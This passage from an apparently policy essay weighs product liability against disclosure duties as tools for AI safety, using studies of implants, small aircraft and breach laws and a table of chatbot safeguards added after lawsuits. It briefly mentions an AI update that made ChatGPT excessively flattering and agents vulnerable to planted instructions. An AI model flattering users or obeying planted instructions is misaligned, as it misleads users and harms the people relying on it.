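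Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found a drawback of liability that is more relevant to foundation models. In 1990 a company that made jaw implants went bankrupt, and injured patients sought compensation from DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the implants' Teflon. Suppliers realised that a cheap component could expose them to enormous claims. Galasso and Luo compared innovation in implants with innovation in other medical technologies before and after these events, to remove trends common to both groups. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

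A foundation model is in some ways like the Teflon used in medical implants. When a small app maker goes bankrupt, the model's developer is often the richest company left to sue, as the Teflon supplier was. A developer that earned $6,000 a year from a medical app that could lead to a $300,000 claim might stop supplying medical apps altogether, as some polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

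The comparison is limited because DuPont sold a general material and knew little about jaw implants, whereas a model's training strongly influences what an app tells its users. A developer can also respond in ways DuPont could not, such as monitoring how customers use the model or requiring safeguards for medical questions. The study therefore supports protecting suppliers of harmless components more strongly than it supports protecting a developer whose model is itself defective.

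Actual lawsuits have a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) matched lawsuits against leading medical device companies with new product launches. Companies that were sued and others selling the same type of device launched fewer new devices, but the decline did not spread to other types and patenting did not slow. By analogy, suits over companion chatbots might reduce launches of those chatbots without affecting coding agents. Whether fewer launches are a benefit depends on whether the missing products would have been safe, which launch counts do not show.

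The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find it harder to judge new technologies than familiar ones, so they may penalise a product for creating a new kind of risk even if it is safer overall. For example, the developer of a chatbot that prevents many suicides by talking to people at night could still be sued over one user it harmed, and the people it helped would have no reason to go to court.

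### Whether users take more care

Liability can also change how customers behave. In 1994, Congress ended most product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study what happened when owners could no longer sue. The manufacturers could not redesign planes they had built decades earlier, so a change in accidents would mostly reflect the behaviour of owners and pilots.

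The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when aircraft manufacturers' liability ended, according to Tabarrok's summary in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Much of the drop came from people flying somewhat less and differently.

An AI developer could cite this result to argue that users should bear the losses their agents cause. The argument is reasonable for a company that gives a coding agent access to its only copy of a database, since the company could easily have made a backup. It is much weaker for a teenager, or for a consumer who cannot see hidden text in an email. Pilots, by contrast, are trained, can inspect their aircraft and may die if they are careless.

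The study also cannot show that ending liability makes new products safer, because it excluded manufacturers' design decisions. An AI developer that still runs its model can change the model at any time, so ending the developer's liability would remove an incentive to make it safer that the makers of old planes no longer had.

Rising liability costs may also have made flying small aircraft more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, concluded that these costs reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Some also built their own planes, which crashed more often.

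Developers of hosted models can retire old versions, so users would not keep them for decades. The closer parallel is a user who finds a commercial chatbot too expensive or too cautious and downloads an open-weight model with its safety training removed. Nobody has shown that liability causes many people to switch in this way, but such switching would reduce the benefit of making commercial products safer.

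### Whether disclosure duties work

Some scholars would rely less on liability and more on requiring companies to report what goes wrong. The best evidence on this approach comes from US state laws that require companies to notify people whose data has been stolen. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission across states that adopted such laws at different times, and found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

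That is a modest gain, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of breach notification laws as "far from settled". In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari compares each state with a weighted combination of other states that had similar trends before the law. Kesari argues that averages hide large differences, because some laws also require notice to regulators or let victims sue.

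The CRA's reporting duty is broader than the one in these data breach laws because it covers attacks that steal no personal data and requires reports to authorities as well as users. A data breach victim can respond to a warning by freezing their credit, but someone who learns that an agent is vulnerable to planted instructions may have no option except to stop using it.

Liability can also discourage disclosure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies trying to limit their liability may prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide the results of accident investigations so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. Other companies then cannot learn from the accidents.

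*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that after cyberattacks, the lawyers whom insurers supplied to manage the response sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been missing, so insurers lacked the data to learn which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect greater AI liability to produce similar results, including symbolic safeguards that look good in court, and they prefer California's law on reporting by large AI developers.

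Their evidence about concealment is persuasive, but their case for abandoning liability is less so, because a company has a reason to hide bad test results from regulators and customers even if nobody can sue. The PLD's presumption against developers that withhold evidence makes concealment riskier, though it does not help if the developer never recorded the results.

### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

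Several companies added safeguards soon after families sued over chatbots. The table shows the main changes and what else might explain them.

| Change | Lawsuit that came first | Other possible causes | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces a stricter model for minors and a reminder after an hour's use, October 2024 | Garcia's, filed the same day | Plans made before the suit, fear of bad publicity | No public measurement of harm |
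| OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT, September 2025 | The Raines', filed in August | A warning from 44 attorneys general, press coverage | No public measurement of harm |
| OpenAI changes how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis, October 2025 | The Raines' | A federal inquiry, press coverage | Better results in the company's own tests |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | Several families' | Regulators' questions, a new California law, a proposed federal ban | No public measurement of harm |
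| Meta restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers, August 2025 | None over a death linked to its chatbots | A Reuters investigation, pressure from senators | No public measurement of harm |

Character.AI must have started work on its first changes before Garcia sued, because no company can build and test such features in a day. The lawsuit may therefore have been irrelevant, or the company may have expected one and acted early. Liability is supposed to work through such expectations, so its influence is hard to see from dates alone.

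Character.AI sacrificed much more with its later ban on open-ended chats, because it gave up a group of users entirely. It cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors, and California had passed its law on companion chatbots earlier that month. By making the deaths public, the lawsuits probably contributed to all of this, as Goldberg and Zipursky's argument would predict, but nobody can say whether they were necessary.

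The bankruptcy also makes it unclear whether the changes will last. In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They were reserving the right to object, so their notice did not itself bind any buyer.

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI announced its plans for the controls within days of the Raines' lawsuit. The attorneys general had written to OpenAI and other AI companies the day before the suit, so the timing does not show how much the lawsuit influenced the decision.

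The parental controls work only if the parent knows about the account and the teenager agrees to link it. A study of their effect would have to count how many at-risk families turned them on, because families that already supervise their children closely may be the most likely to do so.

The best published evidence is on crisis responses. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Unacceptable replies therefore fell by about three-fifths. The company chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so these are not the rates ordinary users would see.

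The model's behaviour changed, as supporters of liability hope. But the test measured replies, and a better reply does not always prevent a death. OpenAI also designed the test and decided what counted as acceptable. An outside researcher could check the result by running the same conversations through both versions, if OpenAI kept the old one available.

Companies also make design changes without first being sued. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, because users complained. Meta's restrictions followed a news report about its internal rules for chatbots. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of agents before California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face. In that case the harm was public and lawsuits were likely, so fear of liability may still have played a part.

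A stronger study would need a comparison group. Character.AI's ban provides one because it covers users just under 18 but not those just over, much as the 1994 law separated planes by age. If the ban protects teenagers, harm linked to chatbots should fall among 17-year-olds and stay about the same among 18-year-olds. Researchers would have to allow for teenagers who lie about their age or move to another chatbot. They would also need a more common outcome than suicide, such as emergency visits for self-harm, because deaths in such narrow age groups are so rare that a study could detect only a very large effect.

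California's duties for companion chatbots began in January 2026, and researchers could also compare later trends there with those in states that had no such law, as Romanosky and colleagues did for data breaches. The comparison would fail if developers introduced the same safeguards everywhere, which would benefit users in other states but leave researchers with no unaffected group.
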